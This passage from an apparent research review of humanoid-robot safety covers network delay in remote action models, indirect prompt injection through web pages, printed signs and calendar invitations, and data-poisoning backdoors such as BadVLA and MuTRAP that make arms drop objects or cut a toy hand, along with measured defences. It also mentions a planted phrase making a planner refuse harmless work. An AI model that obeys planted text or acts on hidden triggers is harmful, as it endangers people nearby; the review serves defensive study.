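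Smooth joins between chunks also have a drawback. While computing the next chunk, the model cannot change the movements it has already fixed, so a separate sensor has to interrupt the arm if someone reaches in. Another method, VLASH, predicts where the robot's own body will be when the response arrives. *EagleVLA* (2026) argues that this does not account for changes in the surroundings, and that the method works less well as delay grows. Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, compared four methods in simulation with delays of up to 20 control steps. Among those that require special training, the most robust exposed the model to simulated delays during training and added no computing time afterwards.

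### What delay does to a task

Many standard tests cannot measure the effect of delay, because nothing in the simulated scene moves while the model computes. Wen and colleagues therefore tested a simulated arm on slowly moving objects, with 200 attempts per setting. The arm paused while waiting for each response. When the objects moved at 0.1 m/s, a delay of 100 milliseconds cut the arm's success rate at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5% to 40.5%. Its success rate at picking up a bowl from a moving cabinet fell less, from 86.5% to 74%. When the objects were almost still, even a 200-millisecond delay changed success rates by only a few percentage points.

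Outdated images interfere most with precise tasks, such as placing a bowl within 3 cm of the centre of a plate that moves 2 cm in 200 milliseconds. Pauses are most harmful when the arm has to follow a moving object, such as the handle of a drawer in a moving cabinet.

Letting the arm move while the model computes can recover much of the performance lost to delay, but not for every model. With a 200-millisecond delay, the success rate for dropping a package into a moving basket rose from 48.5% to 81.5% with π0.5, the model that Black and colleagues used. With Nvidia's GR00T N1.7, it rose only from 30% to 32%.

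The team also ran a small test on a real desktop arm, with five attempts per setting. The arm succeeded in every attempt with a stationary target, even with a delay of 467 milliseconds. When the target was a small bag moving at 2 cm/s, the arm picked it up and put it in a bowl in three of five attempts with a delay of 267 milliseconds and in none at 467.

People move much faster than any of these objects. The fastest simulated target moved at 0.2 m/s, whereas a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 16 cm in 100 milliseconds. These results therefore probably understate how hard it is for an android to hand someone a cup or keep out of their way.

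A higher rate of task success also doesn't necessarily mean that a robot is safer for bystanders. In the simulation, at a delay of 200 milliseconds, the pausing arm stood still for four of every nine time steps. The simplest schedule without pauses succeeds more often because it keeps the arm moving during that time. But those movements are based on images that are just as old on average, so someone who reaches into the workspace may be safer next to the arm that pauses.

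### A test on a real humanoid

Wang and colleagues, most of them at XPENG Robotics, tested a humanoid with two dexterous hands. They split its model into a slow part that interprets the scene and a fast part that computes movements from a fresh image 20 times a second. The fast part uses the slow part's most recent result instead of waiting for a new one. The robot picked up groceries and household objects and put them where it was told. It succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts, compared with 16 of 24 when it waited for the whole model.

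A difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but delay may not explain all of it. The two systems also joined their chunks differently, and Wang and colleagues attributed the difference to jerks at the joins and less accurate grasps. Messages between the parts took only about a millisecond, so the test is weak evidence of how either system would perform on a poor network.

Their simulations suggest that training on outdated input matters more than speed. Without that training, the split model did slightly worse than the waiting model at three of four model sizes and no better at the fourth. The split model did better at every size once it had the training, but by only 1 to 6 percentage points. Each figure comes from 250 attempts, so chance could produce differences of that size.

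The same split could work over a cloud connection. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization* (2026), the cloud model works from a delayed image, and a small local neural network adds information from the current one.

### Onboard, nearby or in the cloud

Wen and colleagues also estimated how well the same model would set the bowl on a plate moving at 0.075 m/s if it ran on different computers. They combined measured computing times with assumed network delays and looked for the best schedule for each computer.

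| Computer and connection | Delay | Success in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Thor, onboard | 73 ms | 84.5% |
| Desktop graphics card nearby, Wi-Fi 7 | 38 ms | 95% |
| Shared data-centre processor, 5G, at most 5 requests a second | 43 ms | 82% |
| Data-centre processor in a slow cloud region | 218 ms | 41.5% |

A good nearby computer beat the onboard one, and the slow cloud did far worse than either. The simulation favored the remote computers by keeping the network delay constant and, slightly, by rounding the onboard computer's delay up to 100 milliseconds. Actual reaction times would be longer in every row because, as *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026) explains, such figures usually leave out the time the robot needs to carry out the movements after receiving them.

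A common argument for remote computing is that onboard computers are too slow. *RoboECC* (2026) gives a rate of 3 to 5 updates a second for unoptimised models, when control needs more than 30. Newer hardware and action chunks weaken that argument. Thor takes 73 milliseconds per chunk, so it can deliver almost 14 chunks a second, each with several movements.

How much capability an onboard model loses depends on the task. Google DeepMind's earlier generation showed a moderate loss in fine handling. In Wang and colleagues' simulations of tasks such as stacking and sorting, using a language model ten times larger raised the success rate only from 65.5% to 65.9%, although two medium-sized models reached about 69%. A larger model might still be better at recognising that a bottle contains bleach, which the simulations did not test.

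Large models also make many mistakes that the network does not cause. According to Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2*, an Apollo humanoid running the July 2026 version of Google's action model picked up objects from a table in 68.4% of attempts and from the floor in 45.7%. The accompanying planner was off by 0.96 seconds on average in judging when an action should stop or was complete, about four times the 250-millisecond delay of Google's first model.

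If a robot runs its model onboard, a dropped connection or cloud provider outage can't interrupt its movements, and other robots' requests can't delay the model's response. Google DeepMind recommends its onboard model for places with an unreliable connection or none.

Robots that run their models onboard can still pause for long periods or act on very old images. EagleVLA describes long pauses between chunks of actions on slow onboard computers. *CLIFT* (2026) used Google's onboard model to control a Unitree G1 and had it finish each 1.6-second chunk before planning the next. By the end of a chunk, a person could have walked more than 2.5 m since the last image. A separate controller kept the robot balanced but could not determine whether the arms should still be moving.

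Even Figure's Helix, which runs entirely on the robot, has a slow part and a fast part. Wang and colleagues note that Figure trains it with a fixed time offset between the two, matched to the delay on the robot. A fixed offset is reasonable when the delay hardly varies, but network delay varies a lot, so a remote model needs training on a range of delays.

### Unsteady networks and duplicate servers

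Most of these experiments used good networks or a constant artificial delay, yet communication sometimes caused trouble. *Acting While Understanding* (2026) describes a split that raised a server's output from 8.7 to 19.7 updates a second, but the remaining communication and control overhead made it hard for a robot to follow 20 commands a second reliably.

A shared server also needs a rule for which robot to serve first. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) mentions an earlier system that gives priority to robots with the fewest movements left. That prevents pauses, but a robot with a person beside it may have to wait because it still has plenty of movements left.

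Researchers have tried to make cloud responses more dependable with FogROS2, software that moves parts of a robot's programs to remote servers. One version, FogROS2-LS, connects the robot to one of several servers and switches to another when the first gets too slow. Chen and colleagues point out that noticing the problem and switching takes time, which a moving robot may not have. *FogROS2-FT* (2024) avoids the switch by running copies of the program in different regions and data centres, chosen by delay and cost, and sending every request to all of them. If one server fails, the robot loses no time as long as another answers. FogROS2-PLR, the version by Chen and colleagues, also uses separate networks.

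Running copies of a movement model on several servers is harder than doing the same with an ordinary program. Models like π0.5 start each chunk of movements from random noise, so two servers can return different plans for the same images. To join one chunk smoothly to the next, the robot would have to send every server the rest of its current chunk along with the images.

### People nearby and broken connections

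Black, Wen, Wang and their colleagues scored how well or how quickly the robot did its task, but none measured contact force or how close the robot came to a person. Most of their trials used robot arms at tables, and Black and colleagues tested legged movement only in simulation.

A few experiments involve people. *Social Humanoid* (2026) describes a G1 robot that uses external computers to respond to a person's movements. At its fastest settings, the median delay over 200 measurements was 308 milliseconds, long enough for someone to walk half a metre. The team tested the robot first in simulation, then hanging from a frame, and finally without support. They also limited its turning speed. These precautions protected the participants, but they don't provide an estimate of injury risk.

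*How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) also uses a G1. Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google direct it from the cloud, and a smaller model runs on a local computer for comparison. All of them receive the same safety documents, and sensors track proximity and the edge of the workspace. The experiment tests whether the models follow safety rules, not how quickly a robot stops.

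Apparently nobody has published a test that involved cutting the connection to a remote movement model while a humanoid was walking or holding something. The closest is the Siemens experiment by Ding and colleagues, but they cut a connection that carried stop commands, and the G1's own computer controlled its walking. A humanoid that lost its movement model would also have to handle a half-finished chunk of movements and anything it was holding.

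## Laboratory tests of robots that act on live content and instructions

A planner that searches the web while the robot works takes in text that nobody has checked for use in robot planning, even when the connection is steady. Bad text is hazardous because of its meaning, so force sensors and faster networks do little against it.

### How a web page becomes a movement

Google's current planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can call Google Search while it directs a robot, as Google describes. Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, a page for developers, adds Google Maps, the reading of given web addresses and "computer use", in which a model operates software through its screen. Google DeepMind also mentions Google Calendar. A lookup runs roughly as follows:

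1. The planner receives the spoken request and the latest camera images.
2. If it lacks a fact, it outputs a search query instead of a step for the robot.
3. The search service returns text, which the software adds to the request and the images.
4. The planner processes all of this together and outputs the next step, such as a sentence for the action model or a command to a connected lock.

The robot's AI model receives the owner's request, web pages and any writing in the camera images as input. Developers can label each part, but the model may still treat a sentence from a web page as an order. In indirect prompt injection, someone exploits this weakness by placing instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page or a sign, and the model follows them.

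### One packet of biscuits and three failures

A parent might ask a humanoid robot to bring some biscuits to a visiting child who has a nut allergy. The robot's camera can't see the ingredients on the back of the packet, so its planner looks up the brand.

The page may be out of date. If it lists last year's recipe and the maker has since added hazelnut paste, an android that relies on the page will still serve the biscuits. A more capable model would make the same mistake unless it checked the page's date or a second source.

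The page may also be correct but describe a different product. Suppose a maker sells plain and hazelnut biscuits in similar packets, and the search finds the plain ones while the android is holding the hazelnut ones. A second source doesn't help, because it would also be right about the plain biscuits. The planner has to compare the page with the packet. The technical report *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a related error that didn't involve a web search. Google's testers asked the planner to point to salt and vinegar crisps, and it pointed to a bag of jalapeño crisps.

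Finally, the page may contain an instruction that the planner obeys, such as a line someone added to make AI assistants recommend the product or unlock the front door. The ingredient list on the same page can still be accurate.

The planner can also get the answer wrong by skipping the web search and treating the biscuits as safe. A test of live retrieval would have to distinguish this error from the other three.

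Google's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* describes eight long tasks done by two robots, each with a pair of fixed arms. Three of the tasks needed a web search: sorting rubbish, dealing with a nut allergy and making a mushroom risotto. Across the tests, planning failures fell from 25.5% to 9% when Google replaced a general model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with its robot planner of the time. If both had the same access to search, most of the general model's planning failures came from the model rather than the web.

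Bad pages could have caused all of the remaining 9% or none of it. Google sorted failures into planning, movement, and misjudging when a step was finished, so an error caused by a bad page would count as a planning failure.

No published robot test appears to separate errors caused by live retrieval from the model's own errors. Existing tests mostly cover planted instructions, usually on paper in front of a camera. A fairly simple experiment could give a planner the same kitchen scene many times, with no web page, a correct page, an outdated page, a page about a similar packet or a page with a planted instruction, and compare how often it chose the wrong biscuits.

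### Signs and notes in front of the camera

In *CHAI* (2025), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues placed printed signs in view of a robotic vehicle. A second vehicle blocked its path, so the correct command was to stop. The team photographed the scene in different light and from different positions, and recorded the commands AI models gave for each photograph. Without a sign, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrongly told the vehicle to proceed in 4.3% of cases. The rate rose to 87.8% with a sign on the blocking vehicle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, a model that anyone can download, the rate rose from 17.4% to 54.3% and 42.1%, respectively.

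In one explanation, GPT-4o identified the vehicle ahead and the risk of a collision but still recommended moving because of the sign. Better obstacle recognition would not have prevented this error.

If the model that plans an android's work also decides when to stop, as ER 2 does when it stops a robot near a person, one misleading sign might defeat both functions. A separate distance sensor would not have this weakness because it cannot read signs.

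Burbano and colleagues also tested a simulated drone that had to choose between two roofs. It always landed on the clear roof until the team put a sign on the cluttered one, and then it landed there in 92% of runs. These rates apply to an attacker who knows the robot's task and its developers' standing instructions, and who uses software to search for effective signs. Some simple signs the team tried first had no effect.

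Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, used ordinary printed notes without that preparation. They photographed a robot arm's workspace with three coloured baskets and asked three models to plan where to put a piece of fruit. Each photograph showed one of 20 misleading notes or a harmless greeting. They tested every note on each model with three arrangements of the table, three wordings of the command and ten repeats, for a total of 5,670 trials. The team scored only the written plans, so the arm never moved.

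When the note was misleading, it had the intended effect on the plan in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. The greeting never redirected a plan. The evidence is weaker than the number of trials suggests, because the ten repeats used the same photograph and command, and the models were set to vary their answers as little as possible. The misleading notes covered only 180 different situations per model.

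The models never followed notes that looked like ordinary labels. When notes were written as if they came from an operator or a safety system, GPT-4o and Gemini followed them in 57 to 80% of trials, depending on the command. More detailed commands gave no protection. Gemini followed 41.2% of all notes when the command spelled out the full sorting rule, compared with 21.3% for the shortest command. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that this is because a note can overwrite a rule that the command states explicitly.

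The researchers attribute Qwen's low compliance rate to its overlooking the notes, and warn that a more noticeable note might work better. Their percentages suggest a more favourable explanation, that Qwen often noticed the note and refused to follow it. Qwen explicitly rejected the note in about 345 answers and followed it in 90, so it complied in about one in five of the answers that mentioned the note. The corresponding rates were 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. The models' explanations are weak evidence either way, because the models had to choose a basket before explaining their choice.

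The results probably apply to a humanoid robot that uses the same model, but the harm depends on the task. Putting medicines in the wrong basket could hurt someone, while making the same mistake with fruit would not. The rates are also a poor guide to current planners, since newer models have replaced all three.

### Invitations that reach the house

Planted text can also arrive through the owner's accounts. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes 14 attacks on Google's Gemini assistants that used text in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. None involved a robot. Some spread from the assistant to other apps on the phone, for example to stream video of the user. Others reached connected devices in the home and so had physical consequences.

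The study rated 73% of the risks to users as high or critical, using a risk assessment adapted from car cybersecurity. The figure does not mean that 73% of the attacks succeeded. The attacks show that products on sale can be attacked this way, but not how often this happens.

An android whose planner reads the calendar and controls the locks would have the same weakness, and an attacker could also make it use its arms. Unlike a conventional takeover, this attack wouldn't need a flaw in the robot's software. An instruction planted in the calendar could make the android unlock the front door without moving, so an onboard safety function that limits speed or force would not prevent it.

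Connected devices can also carry planted text. A doorbell that relays a visitor's message or a fridge that shares its shopping list gives the robot's planner more text from outside the household.

### Writing that the robot should obey

An android can't simply ignore all writing. One note in the basket experiment said that a basket was out of use, and the study counted it as a failure if a model avoided that basket. In a real kitchen, a robot might be right to follow such a note.

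Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested the effects of adding helpful warnings and misleading instructions to images of rooms and to pictures that a program was supposed to edit. They counted an instruction as successful if it moved the plan closer to the goal in the added text than to the user's goal.

In a comparison of seven models, GPT-5 followed none of the misleading texts and only 3.7% of the helpful ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed 5.5% of the misleading texts and 45.3% of the helpful ones. GPT-5 would look safer in a test that used only misleading texts, but it would also miss nearly every warning. A good test therefore also has to include text that the robot should follow.

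The team also ran demonstrations with a small robot arm. A user asked it to put a toy rabbit in a box, and a handwritten note warned that the paint was still wet. The arm's planner, GPT-4o, ignored the note. In another scene, a phrase in a nearby artwork made the planner refuse a harmless request. These individual cases show that both errors can happen on a physical robot, but they don't measure how often.

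Live information can also protect people. If a biscuit maker discovers nuts in a batch that should contain none, the printed label is wrong and a recall notice may be the only correct source. An android that searches before serving could find the notice within hours of publication, while an offline one would rely on the label. A chemical warning could also stop an android from using a bleach cleaner together with an acidic descaler, which releases chlorine gas. Nobody appears to have measured how often a search prevents such harm, so the benefit, like the risk, is hard to quantify.

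### Harmful requests and everyday dangers

Some dangerous instructions come from the robot's user. Early tests such as RoboPAIR (2024) showed that automatically written prompts could make robots controlled by language models accept harmful commands, in simulation and on real machines.

Most results for newer planners come from their makers. For *Gemini Robotics 1.5*, Google had one AI model write hostile requests and another judge the answers. The planner resisted disguised instructions better than before, particularly when it reasoned before answering. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the current planner complies with the company's rules on harmful content about as well as Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general model. Those rules cover the content a model generates, but a robot can also cause harm through its actions. The instruction "Give her the biscuits" contains nothing harmful, but following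 it could be dangerous, depending on what is in the packet.

Many dangers in a home involve no bad intent. ASIMOV, Google's series of semantic-safety benchmarks, tests whether models recognise them. The second version, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts:

- Scenes based on real injury reports. In one, a three-year-old puts a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model has to name the likely injury, rate its severity and say whether warning the grandmother would reduce the risk.
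- Physical limits, such as a maximum weight for each arm. The model has to point to the objects that the robot may lift.
- AI-generated videos of accidents. The model has to identify the last moment at which someone could have prevented the injury.

Labellerr's *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, a vendor's blog post, relays recent figures from Google, whose robot planners improved on Gemini 3.0 Flash by 6% with text and 10% with video on tasks based on injury reports. Google claims that ER 2 is better still at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people, and that it outperforms competing models.

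These comparisons are of limited use in a safety assessment, which depends on how often the model is wrong. A planner that improved by 10% could still miss one danger in 100, or one in three. The scores are therefore not evidence for or against the assumption, made earlier in the bleach example, that the model would overlook 1 in 100 dangerous handovers. Recognising a danger in a question is also easier than noticing it unprompted while clearing a table.

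ASIMOV-Agentic, a newer benchmark from Google DeepMind (2026), comes closer to what a robot has to do. It tests whether a planner refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible and asks a person for help when uncertain. In the biscuit example, asking the parent would often be the best response. But a robot that asked about every packet would be of little use, so such a test also needs to count unnecessary questions.

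### What the defences achieve and cost

Samarakoon and colleagues repeated their basket experiment with three defences. The percentages are the share of plans that did what the misleading note intended.

| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% | |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in the scene | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% | The model may ignore real warnings |
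| Having the model check the plan in a separate query | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% | One more query per plan |
| Covering all writing before the model sees the image | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | The robot cannot read labels |

None of the defences made the models worse at sorting fruit, but this is a weak test of the defences' drawbacks because the task required no reading. A humanoid robot that covered all writing could not use labels to tell plain biscuits from hazelnut ones. Instructing the models to ignore text was also unreliable. GPT-4o still followed two of the notes every time when the command contained the full sorting rule.

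Chang and colleagues measured this drawback in a picture-editing program that used GPT-4o. When a filter removed all embedded instructions, the program followed no misleading text, but it followed no helpful warnings either. They then used three separate queries. The first extracts the writing in the image, the second judges whether it is a legitimate warning, and the third makes the plan. In the basic test, the program with this defence followed 99% of helpful warnings and 1.1% of misleading texts, compared with 55.9% and 7.8% without a defence.

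This requires three queries instead of one. If each takes 0.35 s, the plan arrives after 1.05 s. That is only a short wait before the android starts to move. But if the android is already moving and needs a warning about someone approaching at 1.6 m/s, that person comes 1.1 m closer during the two extra queries.

Errors by the judging step can also be serious. When it classifies a text as helpful, the program ignores the user's request and follows only the text, so a misleading text that passes determines the whole plan. The judgement was correct in 99.2% of cases in the basic test. At that rate, a household android that came across 200 pieces of writing a day (an assumed figure) would misjudge one or two of them. Most of these errors would be trivial, such as misjudging a slogan on a cereal box, but an attacker would try to cause serious ones.

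Designers can also limit what outside text can trigger. After the planner has read a web page, ordinary software, instead of the AI model, could block commands to locks, ovens and payment services unless the owner confirms them. Text on the page can't change that software, even if it misleads the model. The owner would be interrupted more often, which neither Samarakoon nor Chang measured. The limit also wouldn't prevent harm from permitted actions, such as bringing someone the wrong biscuits.

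A useful refinement would let outside text make the android more cautious but never less cautious. A recall notice could stop it from serving the biscuits, but a web page could not override the parent's warning about nuts. Planted text could still make the android refuse useful work, as the artwork did with the robot arm. Refusing is usually safer than obeying, except when the android is already holding a hot pan or someone needs its help.

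Burbano and colleagues point to another option for homes, accepting instructions only from known people. They consider this workable in a closed group such as a household but not on a public street. It suits commands better than facts, because facts such as recall notices come from strangers.

These defences work best in combination. TranSpread's press release *When AI enters the physical world, safety gets real* (2026) describes a survey of robot security, which concluded that no single filter is enough. According to the survey, strong laboratory results also may not carry over to noisy everyday surroundings.

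Even together, these defences address planted instructions far better than wrong or misapplied facts. A plan check like the one Samarakoon and colleagues tested compares the plan with the owner's command. If the robot relies on an out-of-date web page, the plan to "bring the biscuits" still matches the command, so the check approves it. To catch that error, the checker would need a second, more recent source. To catch a mix-up between two similar packets, the robot would have to turn the packet over and read the label, but it could not read the label if all writing were covered.

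## Laboratory tests of poisoned training data and faulty updates

An error in the training data becomes part of the model. The next over-the-air update can then install it on every humanoid robot in the fleet, whereas a misleading web page can affect only the robots that look it up. Researchers have tested both deliberate and accidental errors in training data, mostly on robot arms.

### From one recording to the whole fleet

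*SOP* (2026) describes a system that trains a vision-language-action model while robots are using it:

1. The operator installs the same trained model on every robot.
2. Each robot works with the model and uploads recordings, including moments when a person stepped in to correct it.
3. A training program in the cloud mixes the new recordings with older ones and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour.
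4. The robots download the new parameters and carry on working.

An error can enter in the second step, for example through a faulty camera, or in the third, through outside data. Zheng reports that data companies in China offer crowdsourced collection, labelling, cleaning and format conversion, so several firms may handle a recording before a model is trained on it. Some datasets of human movement now contain 500,000 hours, which would take one inspector 250 years to watch at 2,000 hours a year.

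The error spreads because the robots share one set of parameters. They don't always update at the same time. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) covers 96 robots, and those on the same task may run different versions. This slows the spread, but an operator then has to know which version each robot runs.

### Hidden triggers in action models

In data poisoning, someone alters training data to change what a model learns. The aim may be to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present.

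*BadVLA* (2025) tested backdoors in simulated robot arms, with a coloured block, a red mug or a red stick as the trigger. The attacker needed control of the training process, which an outside company would have if a robot maker paid it to train the model. When the trigger was in view, the arm began normally, then drifted off course and missed the object. The backdoor made tasks fail but could not make the arm perform a specific action.

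*TMT* (2026), which proposes a backdoor detector, illustrates another attack in which the trigger makes the gripper open. The failed task could still hurt someone, for example if an android dropped a pan of hot oil.

Making a robot carry out a different task is harder. *AttackVLA* (2025) tested a backdoor of this type in simulation, where it worked in 75 to 82% of runs on two sets of simpler tasks but in only 28% on long ones. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 69% on long tasks with about 1% of the demonstrations altered. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that long tasks offer less protection than the 2025 results implied.

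Huang and colleagues also tested a real arm, which learned each of four tasks from 200 normal demonstrations and two altered ones. The trigger was an extra blue cup on the table. With the cup present, the arm ignored its instruction and put the cup on a plate, as the attacker intended, in 46 of 80 attempts. It failed at the instructed task in 72 of those 80 attempts, but it also failed in 32 of 80 without the cup, so the 46 of 80 result is the better measure of the backdoor.

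The attack in *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) needs the least access, and anyone who can add recordings to a shared dataset could attempt it. Bühler and Schutera trained a small desktop arm to put a Lego brick on a black square, using 320 normal recordings and three altered ones. When the instruction contained a made-up word, the arm moved to one fixed posture and stayed there. On an android, such a backdoor could lock the arms while the robot was supporting a person.

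Training on a single altered recording cut the model's success rate with the made-up word to 6.7%. The word also lowered the unpoisoned model's success rate, from about 50% to 28%, so the recording accounts for only part of the drop.

In *BadVLA*, by contrast, poisoning the data alone ruined the model even without the trigger, which a developer would notice at once. The Lego arm's behavior was probably easier to learn, because holding one posture is simpler than making the random movements in the *BadVLA* comparison.

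### MuTRAP and the toy hand

The planner can also contain a backdoor. In *MuTRAP*, a paper accepted for the 2026 robotics conference IROS, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) poisoned language models that plan household tasks. They put the backdoor in a small add-on that adapts the main model to one robot's tasks. The main model stayed unchanged on its server, so inspecting it alone would miss the backdoor. The attacker had to train the add-on or supply its training data.

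The team then connected a poisoned planner to a robot arm on a wheeled base. When a request to serve an apple included a trigger word, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and moved to cut a toy hand. The project page, *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, has videos of one such run and one harmless run on the real robot. The demonstration shows that a robot can carry out such a plan, but not how often it would.

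*Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) presents the experiment as a warning about humanoids, although no humanoid was tested. The planning result could still apply to them, because a planner can return the same list of steps for any robot that can hold a knife. An onboard force limit might not help much, since a sharp knife cuts with little force.

The table compares the four attacks.

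| Test | Machine | Data altered | With the trigger | Without the trigger | Attacker's access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadVLA* | Simulated arms | Attacker changes the training method | 0 to 5% of tasks succeed | 93 to 100% succeed | Control of training |
| Huang and colleagues | Real arm | About 1% | 57.5% of runs follow the attacker's task | 60% succeed (62.5% for a clean model) | Control of training |
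| Bühler and Schutera | Real arm | About 1% | No task succeeds | About 50% succeed | Adding recordings |
| Al Nahian and colleagues | Planner, scored on written plans | 10% for each trigger in most tests | 97 to 100% of the harmful steps appear | Over 99% score for avoiding harmful steps | Training the add-on or supplying its data |

The score in the last row gives partial credit for finding the knife and picking it up, which are two of the three harmful steps. Even at the lowest score, 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have included the cut. The models were freely available and had at most 8 billion parameters, making them much smaller than the leading commercial models.

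*FlowHijack* (2026) argues that an attacker cannot easily slip a trigger word into a user's request unnoticed, so it uses objects as triggers instead, such as an upturned cup or an open drawer. This objection to trigger words is weaker for an android that reads web pages and calendars, because an attacker could put the word in those sources. Al Nahian and colleagues added a trigger word to short requests, so their results don't show whether it would work inside a long page.

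Backdoors can also go off by accident. When Al Nahian and colleagues gave a planner ten triggers chosen by hand, unrelated words set off the harmful plan in up to 71.6% of tests. With triggers chosen by an optimisation program, the rate was 2.5%. A backdoor that often goes off by accident is more dangerous in everyday use, but also much easier to discover.

### Finding and removing a backdoor

Further training on clean data may not remove a backdoor from a poisoned model. In simulation, Huang and colleagues found that it lowered the attack's success rate only from 86.4% to 73.4%, while normal performance fell from 95.2% to 90.2%. *BadVLA* retrained its models on new tasks, and the attack still scored between 71% and 100% on them. A robot maker that downloads a poisoned model and adapts it to its own android could therefore pass on the backdoor without knowing.

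Monitoring the model while it runs looks more promising. *TrustVLA* (2026) cut the success rate of the *BadVLA* attack from nearly 100% to between 0.6 and 9.5% in simulation, and raised no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs. That result is statistically compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 0.15%, which would mean about one false alarm every three days for an android that does 200 tasks a day. *TrustVLA* appeared four months before the attack by Huang and colleagues, so its results don't cover that attack.

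A poisoned planner may be easier to detect if it writes its plans in words. A separate check, like the one Samarakoon and colleagues used against misleading notes, could look for a step such as "cut hand". This check would not work on Figure's planner, which does not output text.

### Updates that help on average and harm in rare cases

An update can make a fleet of robots more dangerous even without an attack. Robots record mostly common situations, so a model trained on those recordings may improve at common tasks and get worse at rare ones.

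Suppose that 10,000 androids each do 50 tasks a day, and that a toddler is within reach during one task in 1,000. An update lowers the failure rate from 5% to 3% in ordinary tasks but raises it from 5% to 50% near toddlers. The update looks like a success because the overall failure rate falls from 5% to about 3.05%, but failures near toddlers rise from 25 to 250 a day. These figures are invented, but the same pattern appears in experiments.

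In *F4R* (2026), an update based on a robot's failures raised its success rate at putting fruit in a basket from 65% to 100%, but its success rate at putting a cup on a coaster fell from 60% to 50%. The average rose from 62.5% to 75%, which hid the loss. The four task rates are all multiples of five, which suggests about 20 attempts per rate, so the drop might be two extra failures and could be due to chance.

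*Recursive Self-Improvement of Visuomotor Policies through Local Recovery Supervision* (2026) reports results for ten tasks with ten scenes each. Ordinary further training raised total successes only from 77 to 78, with performance getting worse on four tasks and better on three. Successes at putting cream cheese in a bowl fell from five to three. Training the robot to recover from mistakes produced 88 successes. It fixed 18 of the failures seen with ordinary further training but failed in 8 cases where that training had succeeded. The net gain of 10 was not statistically significant.

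The same trade-off occurs with software that corrects a robot at run time. In 3,000 paired trials, the add-on in *Back on Track* (2026) turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures. For safety, the kind of failure in those 102 trials matters most, because tipping over a bottle, as this robot sometimes did, is worse than dropping a spoon.

An update can also make safeguards less effective without changing them. *RoboCoEvo* (2026) found that a robot's typical failures shift as its model improves, so recovery programs written for an older version no longer cover them. For instance, a robot that gets better at taking a jar out of a cabinet has more chances to fail at opening it. An update that changed how a G1 moves might similarly affect the monitor that Sun and colleagues built to judge whether the robot can stop safely, and the monitor would then need testing again.

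### Staged release and rollback

Software companies limit the damage from a bad update by releasing it in stages. They install it on a small share of devices, watch for trouble and then extend it to the rest. If trouble appears, they roll the update back by reinstalling the previous version.

In the toddler example, a first stage might cover 100 of the 10,000 androids for a week. They would do 35,000 tasks, including 35 near a toddler, and fail at about 18 of those 35. The old version would have failed at about two. The company could easily see this increase if it counted tasks near toddlers separately. Otherwise, it would see only that total failures had fallen from the 1,750 expected with the old version to about 1,070.

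A staged release can miss a rarer hazard. If the update causes an accident once in a million tasks, the first stage has about a 3.5% chance of revealing the problem, but the whole fleet would have an accident every two days. A backdoor could pass every stage because the attacker can wait until the release is complete before using the trigger.

Rollback works best if each android stores the previous version onboard, since a bad update might also break the connection. But the previous version may contain the fault that the update was meant to repair. If the backdoor came with the original downloaded model, all later versions probably contain it too. A system like *SOP*, in which robots always use the latest parameters, needs pauses in its updates so that the company has a fixed version to test and, where the rules require it, resubmit for approval.

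### What pooled data adds

Safety is also a strong argument for pooling data. A single android in constant use would encounter a hazard that occurs once in 100,000 hours about once every 11 years. A fleet of 10,000 would encounter it every ten hours, and every robot could learn from the recording.

Experiments have measured part of this benefit. In *Learning while Deploying* (2026), 16 two-armed robots shared one model and improved as the fleet gained experience. They averaged 95% success on eight real-world tasks, including restocking groceries, and improved most on tasks that took three to five minutes. *F4R* offers some evidence that updates can also repair faults, because a second update raised the success rate on the cup task from 50% to 90%.

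Neither result covers rare hazards to people or the time a company needs to repair a whole fleet. Recording a hazard is also not enough, because the training program has to recognise it as one. *Learning from Fleet Experience* scores each run by its outcome. If a score covered only the task, a robot that put the plate away but nearly hit a child would count as a success.

### From the laboratory to the supply chain

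In all these attacks, researchers poisoned their own models. The results show that a robot maker cannot treat normal performance as proof that a model is clean, but they do not show that anyone has poisoned a robot on sale. Bühler and Schutera mention no such robot. Their nearest example from outside the laboratory is a social media post about the chatbot Grok, which had apparently been influenced by text planted across the internet.

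The main uncertainty is how many altered recordings an attack would need in a dataset of realistic size. Three altered recordings among 320 are about 1%. The same share of the 22,900 recordings in a shared collection that Bühler and Schutera describe would be about 230, but the number needed might be much smaller. They cite a finding by Souly and colleagues that 250 altered samples were enough to poison language models of very different sizes, though it is not known whether robot models behave the same way.

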